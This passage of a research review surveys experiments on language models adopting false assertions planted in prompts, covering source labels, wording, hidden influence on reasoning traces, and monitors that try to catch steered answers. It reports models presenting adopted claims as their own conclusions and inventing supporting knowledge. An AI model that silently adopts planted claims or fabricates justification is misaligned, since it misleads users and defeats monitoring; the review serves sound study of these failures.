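Models gave much less weight to an assertion when it was attributed to the patient. For GPT-5.4, the adoption shift for a bare assertion was 71 points when the sentence cited an authority, 53 when it cited nobody and 4 when it cited the patient. Each framing covers about a third of the questions, so the overall figure of 43 points averages two large effects with one close to zero.

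The same pattern holds for invented evidence. Zhou and colleagues report that false claims overturned 69.5% of right answers when they came from an authority, 65.2% when they had no source and 18.5% when they came from the patient. Each question had only one framing, so the right answers in the patient group might have been harder to overturn whatever the source. To rule that out, they swapped the framings on a smaller set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still abandoned 88% of its right answers when the claim came from an authority, 83% when it had no source and 16% when it came from the patient.

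It makes sense to doubt a patient's word about the threshold for a drug. But the models also rated a sentence with no author almost as highly as a clinical guideline, and a reader has no reason to do that. Such a sentence is the closest match to the unsigned note in the valve file.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt. On the three question sets that both experiments used, false claims overturned about 37% of GPT-5.4's right answers with Zhou and colleagues' prompt and 19% with Linzmayer and Elhadad's. The claims were the same, so the way they were presented apparently halved their effect. The order of the results is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

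### Assertions outside medicine

Çelebi and colleagues had their self-declared expert name a wrong option after each of 1,302 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They did not include a version with invented evidence.

The share of answers that matched the expert's wrong option ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5 to 94.0% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Among OpenAI's models, it was 80.3% for GPT-4 and 10.2% for GPT-4.1. These figures overstate how often the most resistant models adopted the expert's answer. GPT-5 matched the expert on 47 questions, but it had already picked that option on 35 of them before the expert spoke. It switched to the expert's answer on only 12 questions, less than 1% of the total. GPT-4 switched on 920, or 71%, and the probability it gave to the asserted option rose by 0.69 on average.

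Çelebi and colleagues also ran a small test without answer options, using 100 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. GPT-4 adopted the expert's wrong answer in 63% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 27% and GPT-5 in 14%. The two newer models did worse than on the multiple-choice test, but the questions were much harder. GPT-5 answered 58% of them correctly unaided, compared with 92% on MMLU, so the test can't show whether answering without options made the models more susceptible.

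GPT-5 almost never gave in to an expert, yet GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, accepted nearly half of the false medical assertions. Harder questions can't fully explain the difference. On the questions taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.6% unaided, close to GPT-5's score on MMLU, and still chose the asserted wrong option 42.5% of the time. The two tests also differ in who makes the assertion. Çelebi and colleagues have the user speak in the first person, whereas the medical sentences cite a guideline, a patient or no source. GPT-5.4 resisted assertions attributed to patients about as well as GPT-5 resisted those from experts, so recent models may have learned to discount a person's opinion but not an impersonal statement. This is a guess, because neither experiment included both kinds of speaker.

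### Whether the reply mentions the assertion

Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how often models mentioned the added sentence on 1,153 questions where it was unattributed. A second model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each reasoning trace and each reply mentioned the sentence, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 samples. A reply counted only if it referred to the assertion itself, for instance by noting that the prompt gave the answer, so concluding "the correct answer is D" was not enough.

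The two open models failed to mention the added sentence in only 2% to 19% of their reasoning traces, but their replies omitted it more often. The table shows how often each model's replies didn't mention the sentence, and how many of those replies chose the option it supported.

| Model | Silent about invented evidence | Silent about a bare assertion | Silent replies that chose the wrong option: invented evidence | Silent replies that chose the wrong option: bare assertion |
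|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10% | 73% | 9% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 93% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% | 2% | 61% |

Multiplying the columns for the bare assertion gives the share of all replies that adopted the asserted answer without mentioning its source. That share is about 64% for R1-14B, 67% for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for GPT-5.4. When models in these experiments adopted an assertion, they usually presented it as their own conclusion.

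When the prompt contained invented evidence, a model that didn't mention the false claim had rarely been swayed by it. But someone who sees only the reply doesn't know whether the prompt contained invented evidence, so they can't infer that a model that doesn't mention the claim wasn't swayed.

The comparison makes the models' handling of invented evidence look better than it was. A reply counted as mentioning a false claim even if it presented the claim as the model's own medical knowledge. In the valve file, that would be like telling the user that the gauge dropped by half within a minute without adding that only an unsigned note mentions the gauge. The user could see the reason and question it but couldn't tell that it came from the note. GPT-4.1 did record whether each mention attributed the claim to the prompt, but the published rates combine both kinds of mention.

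Some models also claim that they already knew the asserted answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 2,763 replies that had followed a false answer planted in the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear outlier, with reasoning that claimed independent knowledge of the false answer in 15.2% of its cases, or about 9% after correction. In one case, the planted text put The Hague in Douglas County, and the model wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. By contrast, a Gemini model's reasoning concluded that the document was wrong, but its answer followed the document anyway.

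A model that openly defers to a user can still invent support for the user's claim. In an example from Çelebi and colleagues, a user claiming to be a mathematics professor told GPT-4 that a false statement about rings, a type of algebraic structure, was true. GPT-4 had correctly explained why the statement was false when the prompt didn't include the professor's claim. This time it explicitly deferred to the professor's expertise, then added that advanced textbooks define rings that way.

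### When the added sentence takes effect

A trace can lead to the asserted answer without ever mentioning the assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad wanted to know where along such a trace the influence builds up. They selected 40 silent traces from R1-14B that had ended in the targeted wrong option, 20 after invented evidence and 20 after a bare assertion. They used only questions where the added sentence had raised the rate of that answer by more than 20 points, judging from ten attempts with the sentence and ten without. They then did the following with each trace:

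1. They cut it off after every fourth sentence, which gave a series of longer and longer openings.
2. They placed each opening after the same question with the added sentence removed, as if the model had begun its reasoning that way unprompted.
3. They let the model finish its reasoning and answer, 30 times for each opening.
4. They recorded how often it arrived at the wrong option.

Since the added sentence had been removed, any pull towards the wrong option had to come from the reasoning the model was given. For a typical trace written after invented evidence, the model chose the wrong option half the time once it had the first 35% of the trace, compared with 72% for a trace written after a bare assertion. Averaged over the length of the trace, the probability of the wrong option was 0.56 for invented evidence and 0.24 for bare assertions. Invented evidence seems to steer the reasoning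 from early on, whereas most of the reasoning after a bare assertion could still have led to a different option.

The experiment has no control for judging what counts as "late". A model that reaches a wrong answer without any prompting may also commit to it only near the end. Checking this would require traces from the unaltered questions that ended in the same wrong options, and Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that they had none. This gap weakens the claim that assertions act unusually late, but doesn't affect the difference between evidence and assertions. The experiment also used only 40 traces, all from the smallest of the three models.

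They repeated the procedure with 40 silent traces in which R1-14B had *resisted* the added sentence, this time leaving the sentence in the prompt. The chance of the wrong option now fell as the openings got longer, dropping to half after 29% of the trace for invented evidence and after 55% for bare assertions. Even with the entire trace, which reasoned towards another answer, R1-14B still had a 0.28 chance of picking the wrong option for assertions, against 0.03 for evidence.

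### Catching an adopted assertion

If models don't report the influence, another model might detect it. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the question without the added sentence, together with either the trace or the reply. It rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. They set the threshold for flagging an answer so that GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged 5% of answers to unaltered questions. The table shows the share of steered answers it caught, first with general instructions and then with a description of the typical signs.

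| What the monitor read | General instructions | With typical signs described |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B, reply | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reply | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, reply | 11% | 19% |

The higher figures are optimistic because the description of the signs came from the same data used for the test. The rates also combine invented evidence and bare assertions, which the monitor didn't always catch equally often. When given the description, it caught 57% of the R1-14B traces steered by invented evidence but only 27% of those steered by a bare assertion. For gpt-oss-120b, it caught 76% and 79%.

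A false alarm rate of 5% is high if steered answers are rare. Suppose one answer in a hundred is steered. If a monitor catches 78% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about one in seven of its alarms will be correct. For GPT-5.4, where the monitor can read only the reply and catches 19%, about one in 27 will be correct.

### Why a bare assertion might beat invented evidence

Models are more easily moved by a bare answer than by a reason for it, possibly because a reason gives them something to check. A model that knows the anatomy of the liver can recognise a false statement about its ducts, but "The correct answer is D" contains no anatomy to check. If this is the explanation, models that know more medicine should reject more of the invented evidence, and the gap between the effects of assertions and evidence should widen. The gap does widen in the order of the models' unaided scores,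 from 10 points for R1-14B to 20 for gpt-oss-120b and 27 for GPT-5.4. Between R1-14B and GPT-5.4, the adoption shift for evidence falls by two-thirds, while the shift for assertions falls by less than a third.

The disclosure figures imply that about 28% of GPT-5.4's replies mentioned the invented evidence but didn't choose the option it supported. With bare assertions, only about 2% of replies did this. GPT-5.4 often considered the false claim and went against it, but it rarely did so openly when the claim was a bare assertion.

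Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a bare assertion of the right answer helped models more than a true medical claim did, by 4.0 points for R1-14B, 2.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 3.3 for GPT-5.4. Checking alone can't explain this, because true claims pass the check and so should help at least as much. The gaps are small, but every model was already above 88%, which left little room for larger ones.

Another explanation for this case is that a model can use a named answer directly. It only has to repeat the letter to act on "The correct answer is D", whereas to act on a claim about liver ducts it has to work out which option the claim supports, and it may fail to. That step should be harder with more options, so the gap should grow. For all three models, the gap was widest on the question set with ten options (17, 21 and 31 points) and narrowest on a set with four (9, 19 and 24). If only the models'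 ability to check claims mattered, we would expect the reverse, because the ten-option set was also the hardest and the models were least able to spot a false claim there. The sets also differ in other ways, so this result is only suggestive. The late effect of assertions in the resampling experiment also fits a model that reasons for a while and then adopts the asserted letter, but the missing control weakens that support.

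Li and colleagues found that a model's own knowledge counted for less when they worked the assertion into a fuller sentence about the question. On CommonsenseQA, being able to answer unaided multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 25.65 with plain assertions and by 13.70 with fuller ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 14.69 and 12.04. Relevant detail can therefore make an assertion more persuasive. But the fuller sentences still stated an answer, so they don't show that a reason would work better on its own.

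The models may also have taken the bare assertion for an answer key. A line reading "The correct answer is D", right below the options of an exam question, looks like something the examiner put there, and trusting the examiner is more reasonable than trusting an unsupported claim. This would explain why the same line lost its effect when it cited a patient, who wouldn't have the key. The explanation is still conjecture, however, because invented evidence also lost most of its effect when it cited a patient, and it doesn't resemble an answer key. The assertions that worked best on GPT-5.4 cited a clinical guideline, which is unlikely to list the answers to an exam.

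The data best support the explanation that models reject false claims they can check, at least as the reason the gap is so much larger for GPT-5.4 than for R1-14B. The evidence that a ready-made answer is easier to use is weaker, and none of these experiments varied either factor on its own. Testing an assertion with a false reason attached would help separate them, such as "The correct answer is D, because this segment drains to the left." This should work about as well as the bare assertion if models mainly respond to having an answer they can reuse, but less well if they mainly reject what they can check.

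Nothing in the valve report could expose an invented gauge reading, and no model knows that valve's history. If false evidence misleads models less in the medical tests because they can check it, a note in the valve file with a made-up reading could mislead them as easily as one that only names the pressure test.

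## Which labels, wordings and sources make models accept an assertion?

In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested whether the label on a passage in the prompt changes the model's answer. A developer building a RAG system could put the valve note after "Reference:" or "Note:", or leave it unlabeled, and many developers treat this choice as a matter of tidiness.

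### One wrong answer under different labels

They took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and did the following with each:

1. They picked one wrong option at random and kept it for every version of the question.
2. They wrote a sentence naming it, such as "The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option.
3. They put the sentence before the question, with a label in front of it or without one.
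4. They asked for the option letter only and recorded whether the model gave the wrong option they had named.

GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no assertion. When the prompt included an assertion naming a wrong option, the model chose that option 95.6% of the time under the label "Instruction:", 80.2% under "Reference:", 72.4% with no label, 71.6% under "Evidence:" and 11.4% under "Example:". On 421 of the 500 questions, it chose the wrong option under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:", and it never did the reverse. The table compares the four models on the conditions they shared.

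| Model | Correct with no assertion | Wrong option under "Instruction:" | Wrong option with no label | Wrong option under "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 could answer the most questions correctly on its own and Llama-3-8B the fewest, yet they accepted unlabelled assertions about equally often. "Example:" had the lowest acceptance rate of any label for every model, but the ranking of the other labels varied. Qwen2.5-7B accepted assertions most often when they were labelled "Hint:" (89.0%). For Llama-3-8B, the most effective label was "Zorple:", a meaningless word that Zhu and colleagues made up. It accepted 88.4% of assertions with that label, 15 points more than with no label.

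These rates include cases where the model would have picked the same wrong option without the assertion, so they are not adoption shifts. If each model's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, GPT-5.5 would still pick the named one 1.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 6.4%. On that estimate, the adoption shift for the assertion under "Example:" was about 10 points for GPT-5.5 and only about 1 point for Qwen2.5-7B.

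GPT-5.5 adopted an impersonal statement on most of these questions, which cover many subjects besides medicine. This result also fits the guess that recent models discount a person's opinion but not an impersonal statement, although the experiment again had no version in which a person made the claim.

### Passages, short answers and arithmetic

In a real prompt, an assertion usually appears within a longer text, and the user rarely asks for a letter as the answer. Zhu and colleagues varied the surrounding text and the answer format with GPT-5.5. In one version, a short passage reported that the answer was a particular option. In another, they listed the options without letters and asked for a short phrase.

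| Version (GPT-5.5) | "Reference:" | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assertion, letter answer | 80.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| Passage, letter answer | 39.4% | 39.2% | 29.8% | 23.2% |
| Direct assertion, short phrase | 76.0% | 52.6% | 15.2% | 5.2% |

The passage halved the adoption rate under "Reference:" and doubled it under "Example:", perhaps because an example passage still presents something as the answer. The rates for the labels were then only 16 percentage points apart. RAG systems mostly supply passages, so their adoption rates are probably closer to 30% to 40% than to 80%.

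Removing the letters cut adoption of the unlabelled assertion from 72.4% to 15.2%. This supports the idea, raised by the medical experiments, that models readily reuse an answer given in exactly the required form. But adoption of the assertion under "Reference:" fell by only 4 points, so ease of copying can't be the whole explanation. A program judged these free replies, and one author who checked 200 of them agreed with it on 87.5%.

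On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the effect almost disappeared. GPT-5.5 never adopted the wrong answer from a misleading "previous solution", and an older DeepSeek model adopted a wrong hint 7.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model resists an assertion when it has to derive the answer itself. Arithmetic alone doesn't give that protection. Li and colleagues tested models on a multiple-choice version of the same problems, and the models kept well under half of their right answers when a source asserted a wrong one. However, those models could simply copy the letter of an answer option, and many were much weaker than GPT-5.5. A model can't derive the answer from the valve report or any other document that leaves the question open, so this protection is missing where assertion anchoring occurs.

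Zhu and colleagues also put one label inside another. In this run, "Reference:" alone gave 82.6% and "Example:" alone gave 11.0%. "Example: [Reference: ...]" gave 28.2% and "Reference: [Example: ...]" gave 26.2%. Two labels with opposing effects would produce such intermediate figures in either order. The result for "Example: [Instruction: ...]" is harder to explain that way, because it was 5.8%, lower than for "Example:" alone, although "Instruction:" is the strongest label by itself. GPT-5.5 seems to have treated the bracketed instruction as part of the illustration.

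### Obeying or believing

A model may read a line that begins "Instruction: The answer is (B)" as an order and reply "B" to comply, without changing which answer it would otherwise give as true. Adoption, as defined here, includes both complying with the line and accepting it as true, and a user who sees only the letter can't tell which happened. But if compliance explains the result, the experiment is weak evidence about how models treat a note in a maintenance file, which contains no instruction.

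Several of the controls don't answer the objection that the model may only be obeying an order. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues calculated how probable each option was just before the model produced its answer. The log probability of the named wrong option minus that of the correct one averaged 9.20 under "Instruction:", 9.15 under "Reference:" and −5.70 under "Example:". If these are natural logarithms, the wrong option was typically about 10,000 times as probable as the correct one under "Instruction:", and the correct one about 300 times as probable as the wrong one under "Example:". This rules out a quirk in how the program read the final output, but not obedience, because a model about to obey would show the same preference. The nested labels don't rule out obedience either, because an obedient model would also ignore an order that appears only as an example.

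Prompts that don't order the model to give that answer provide better evidence. "Reference:" isn't a command, yet it still produced 80.2% adoption for GPT-5.5, and the made-up word produced more adoption than "Instruction:" for Llama-3-8B. When GPT-5.5 had to answer in a phrase, "Reference:" overtook "Instruction:" by 23 points. This is hard to explain if the models were mainly following orders.

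Obedience probably contributes to adoption. When the final line of the prompt told GPT-5.5 to answer "based on the reference above", adoption reached 99.6% under "Reference:". Under "Example:" it was 26.8%, compared with 11.6% when the final line was neutral. So the 95.6% under "Instruction:" likely mixes compliance with acceptance, and the figures for "Reference:" and for no label are safer measures of how far a model relies on an assertion. Even these figures don't prove belief, because a model that can answer with only one letter can't add that it disagrees.

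### How the assertion is worded

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the sentence itself instead of adding a label outside it. They took 3,458 facts and wrote a false version of each in 19 ways, for 65,702 sentences in all. The plain form is "The capital of France is London." A presupposition presents the claim as background, as in "London, the capital of France, contains Buckingham Palace." An imperative tells the reader to remember it, as in "Remember that London is the capital of France." Other versions cite a source, report what somebody believes, add "definitely" or "might", or use a formal, poetic, sarcastic or emotional tone.

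They tested 18 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. After each sentence, a model had to answer whether London is the capital of France and, separately, whether Paris is. Asking both ways guards against a model that simply prefers to say no. The measure is

context-following rate = C / (C + M),

where C counts the facts on which both answers follow the false sentence, and M those on which both keep to what the model knew. Du and colleagues dropped inconsistent replies, and they dropped any fact that the model got wrong without the sentence.

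Imperatives, emotional appeals and citations of a source ranked significantly higher than chance across the models, and weak wording such as "might be" ranked significantly lower. The paper's opening figure also lists formal wording among the effective forms and reports of belief among the ineffective ones. Of the plain assertion, the presupposition and the explicit reminder, only the reminder appears in either group. The ranks show which forms tend to work better, but not by how many points.

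"Remember that" is ambiguous in the same way as "Instruction:", because a model may take it as a request to play along. The result for citations also needs care, because citations and reports of belief seem to use similar sources. In the paper's samples, the citations include Wikipedia, an expert professor and "a random guy on the street", and the reports of belief include the same man and "my professor". If the full set resembles these samples, the two groups differ more in wording than in source. "According to" presents a claim as information, while "believes" presents it as the source's opinion.

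Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, made most models less likely to accept the false sentences. But the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 10.6% more than its base version did, and the smallest Llama followed citations and other mentions of a source much more after tuning. Larger Llama and Gemma models accepted the false sentences less than small ones did, while the tuned Qwen3 models accepted them readily at every size.

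The model already knew every fact in this experiment, so it doesn't follow that tuning or size would help with the valve note.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

A model might also judge an assertion by the kind of text that contains it. In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that compared false medical claims in hospital notes with false claims on Reddit. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1% of the claims in the notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, gives rates of almost 47% and 9%, and an overall rate of about 32%.

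Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release from the researchers' own institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reposts a comment credited to *The Lancet*, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Dennstädt gives the same figures, and Reuters also reports 20 models, so 20 is more likely to be right.

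The researchers used real discharge notes from a hospital database, 140 health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Two physicians had inserted one false recommendation into each discharge note, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding oesophagus. A summary on the trade site HealthManagement.org, *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, says the basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information. "Acceptance" therefore means that a model failed to flag an error when asked to look for one. A model asked only to summarise a note would have had less reason to question it.

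The claims differed along with the source, so the results don't show that models trust doctors five times as much as Reddit. Myths about garlic or mammography circulate widely, and models have probably seen corrections of them in training. The advice about cold milk is mild and new, and it is one line in a long, otherwise accurate note. Models also rarely accepted the false claims in the physicians' short cases, which is evidence against a simple preference for clinical writing. The overall figure of 32% depends on how many items of each kind the study contained, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate.

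In one test, the study kept the claim fixed and repeated each item with ten kinds of faulty argument attached. In the pooled results, models accepted the claim more often when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and also when warned that ignoring it could have serious consequences. Acceptance fell by almost 20 points when they were told that many people supported the claim. Models may treat popularity as a sign of a bad argument, or the odd phrasing may have made them more likely to suspect a fallacy, since the researchers also asked them to look for fallacies.

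The models named in these accounts date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models trained specially for medicine did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

### Knowing that a source is bad and using it anyway

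Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, separate the source from the claim more cleanly. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters that no model could know about, and had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of several websites. Each document carried a matching web address.

In the simplest task, a model received 15 irrelevant web pages and one document from an untrustworthy source, such as a 4chan post, a piece of fan fiction or an unattributed rant. The question asked for a figure from that document, such as an agency's budget. The prompt told the model to disregard any source that wasn't clearly trustworthy and to answer "I don't know" if it had no better source. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of a document that leaves the question open, because the right reply is to abstain and the test records abstentions.

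In another task, the model also received a document from a reliable source, the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, which gave a slightly different figure. That figure was the right answer. The table shows the error rates for both tasks.

| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan against Britannica | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction against Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 91.2% | 33.0% |
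| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 71.3% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 2.8% |

When OpenAI's o3 had both the encyclopedia and the 4chan post, it almost always preferred the encyclopedia, so it could tell which was better. When it had only the 4chan post, it almost always gave the figure from the post. The models ranked sources sensibly but used the best one available, even if that was fan fiction. In the valve file, the inspector's report leaves the question open, so an unsigned note is the only source with an answer, as the 4chan post was when o3 saw it alone.

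Instruction-following can't explain this result, because a model that followed its instructions would have abstained. The scoring may overstate the problem somewhat, because it counts any failure to abstain as an error. A reply that gave the figure and named 4chan as its source would presumably count as an error, even though the user could then judge whether to trust the figure.

Writing out their reasoning helped models when sources conflicted, but not reliably when there was only one source. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro was summarising a Wikipedia-style page and a piece of fan fiction, and began by noting that fan fiction isn't factual. It then drafted a vague sentence about grants, which only the story mentioned, and its final summary named the invented grant programme.

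In this study, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer 27.7% of the time when Reddit contradicted the encyclopedia, compared with 10.3% for 4chan, and models generally accepted claims from Reddit more often than claims from the other poor sources. If a Reddit address made models less likely to accept new claims, they should have accepted fewer of them here. This makes it more likely that the low figure in the Lancet study came from the myths and not from the website.

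Ahdritz and Kleiman published their results in August 2025, and all the models in the table were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the others when given only the bad source, but when Britannica contradicted that source, o3 and o4-mini made fewer errors than Gemini. Newer models may do better at both tasks, but these results can't show by how much.

### Mixing up a belief and a fact

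To handle the valve note properly, a model has to distinguish "the pressure test failed" from "somebody wrote that the pressure test failed". The KaBLE benchmark tests whether models can tell belief from fact. A user writes "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks the model whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether the statement is true or false.

James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on KaBLE's 13,000 questions. According to *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about their paper, newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", the drop was 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones.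 "Newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", models acknowledged the user's belief 28 points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". With "seriously doubt", models acknowledged doubts about false statements 14 points more often than doubts about true ones. "Vaguely remember" and "am certain" express very different levels of confidence but produced almost the same gap, so the models weren't simply responding to how sure the user sounded.

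Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to models judging whether the statement is true instead of whether someone believes it. Models acknowledged 25.1% of the beliefs in false statements when they checked the facts in their reasoning traces, and 75.8% when they didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised the rate for "believe" and three similar expressions from 48.3% to 80.7%, so they can tell a belief from a fact even though they often don't. Telling them to check facts lowered the rate to 37.2%.

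This is the opposite of adopting an assertion, since the model rejects a claim it only had to report. Both errors could come from confusing what somebody believes or writes with what is true. A model that knows the facts may report them in place of the person's belief, and a model that doesn't know them may accept a written claim as fact. KaBLE can test only the first of these, because all its statements are clearly true or false.

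### Which cues carry information about reliability

A cue is a reason to believe a note only if writers who are right use it more often than writers who are wrong. A hedge is a reason to doubt a note, because writers who are wrong use it more often. Suppose the mechanic who is right 80% of the time writes "might be" in half of his wrong notes and an eighth of his right ones. The hedge lowers the odds that he is right from 4:1 to 1:1, so the note no longer favours either test. Models are right to give less weight to "might be", as they did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

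The identity of a source can be very informative if it is genuine, and models make some use of it. They preferred an encyclopedia to 4chan, and in the medical tests they gave less weight to a patient's word. But they still answered without a good source, and they treated a statement with no source almost like one from a guideline.

Labels such as "Reference:" and "Evidence:" usually carry no information about whether a passage is true, because a RAG system typically puts the same label on every passage it retrieves, true or false. The exception would be a system that reserves the label for material somebody has checked. "Instruction:" is no evidence for an assertion either, since it shows what the writer wants the model to do. "Example:" indicates that perhaps nobody is claiming the sentence is true, so models that disregard an assertion under that label are reading it correctly.

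Imperatives and emotional appeals give no evidence that an assertion is true, because a mechanic who guessed can write "remember that" as easily as one who saw the test. Formal clinical prose is some evidence that a discharge note is sound, because clinicians write most of these notes and usually know what they are writing about. But it is evidence about the note as a whole. The false recommendations in the Lancet study were single lines that somebody else had added, so the note's style was no reason to trust them.

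## Do models notice that a document leaves a question open?

A model that answers "the pressure test" from the vague valve report may have failed to detect that the report leaves the question open, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The user sees the same reply in both cases, but fixing the first problem means improving how the model reads the report, while fixing the second means getting the model to use what it has already detected.

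Counting replies can't separate these two failures. To study detection by itself, researchers either ask a model whether a text is ambiguous or look for a sign of ambiguity in the model's internal computations.

### Signs of ambiguity inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

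*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, could classify sentences as ambiguous or not. The researchers started with 40 ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope. They swapped words to keep the ambiguity ("binoculars") or remove it ("dress"), which gave them 1,529 sentences. On sentences structured like the telescope example, the models were right 36% to 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Gemma got the highest score by labeling almost every sentence ambiguous.

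Linear probes did far better on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. They reached at least 90% accuracy from the fifth layer onwards when using the activations for the last noun or the final punctuation mark. Accuracy was 85% to 90% from the twelfth layer at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The information seems to have been available there, yet the model's answers didn't reflect it.

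The probes may have succeeded for a simpler reason, however. Whether a sentence was ambiguous depended mostly on its last noun, with a telescope or something similar making it ambiguous and a dress or a book not. A probe could therefore score well by separating optical instruments from other objects, without any information about ambiguity. A stricter test would train the probe on these sentences and test it on a different kind of ambiguity.

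Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used more varied sentences and also tested whether changing the activations changes the model's judgment. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that remove the ambiguity, and calculated the average difference in activations at one layer:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(ambiguous sentence) − h(clear rewrite)].

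Here h stands for the activations and N for the number of pairs. Nikas and colleagues then added v to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model judged whether a sentence was ambiguous. They measured the model's preference for calling the sentence ambiguous as log P(yes) − log P(no). Intervening in the lower-middle layers shifted this preference more for ambiguous sentences than for their clear rewrites. The researchers describe the effect as weak and say that any conclusion about whether models cleanly represent ambiguity is preliminary.

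One example shows why caution is appropriate. The question was when the current Dalai Lama was born, and the unmodified model correctly classified it as unambiguous, since "current" identifies one person. With v added, the model labeled the phrase slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. In this case, adding v made the model more likely to report ambiguity without making it better at detecting it.

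They also used these directions to guide further training meant to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. On AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous, Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.090. It fell to 0.127 with ordinary further training and to 0.136 when the guided method used random directions, so most of the gain didn't depend on the ambiguity directions.

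Both studies concern sentences with more than one meaning, but the inspector's phrase "after one of the two tests failed" has only one meaning and leaves out which test failed. A model could represent both meanings of an ambiguous sentence perfectly and still not detect that a fact is missing.

### Ambiguity that depends on what a model knows

A reader can miss an ambiguity because they don't know the alternative. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films has just one answer to consider.

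They call the number of correct answers a question admits its world ambiguity. Its model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can give. If W(x) is the set of correct answers to question x, the model's own set is

M(x) = {y in W(x) : the model gives y with non-negligible probability}.

M(x) can be estimated without access to the model's activations. The model is first asked for all plausible answers. For each one, it writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, then answers that question several times. An answer stays in the set if the model reliably gives it in response to its question.

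In a simpler version, they asked the model just once to list every plausible answer. On 35% of 100 questions they had curated by hand, GPT-5.5's list exactly matched the set of answers it could give. This standard is demanding, since one missing or extra answer counts as a failure. Still, even when asked for every plausible answer, a recent model often leaves out some it could give or adds wrong ones.

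A reader doesn't need such background knowledge to see that the valve report leaves the question open, because the inspector wrote "one of the two tests". But suppose the inspector had written that "the standard test" failed, in a trade with two standard tests. A model that had learned about only one of them would reasonably think the report identified which test failed.

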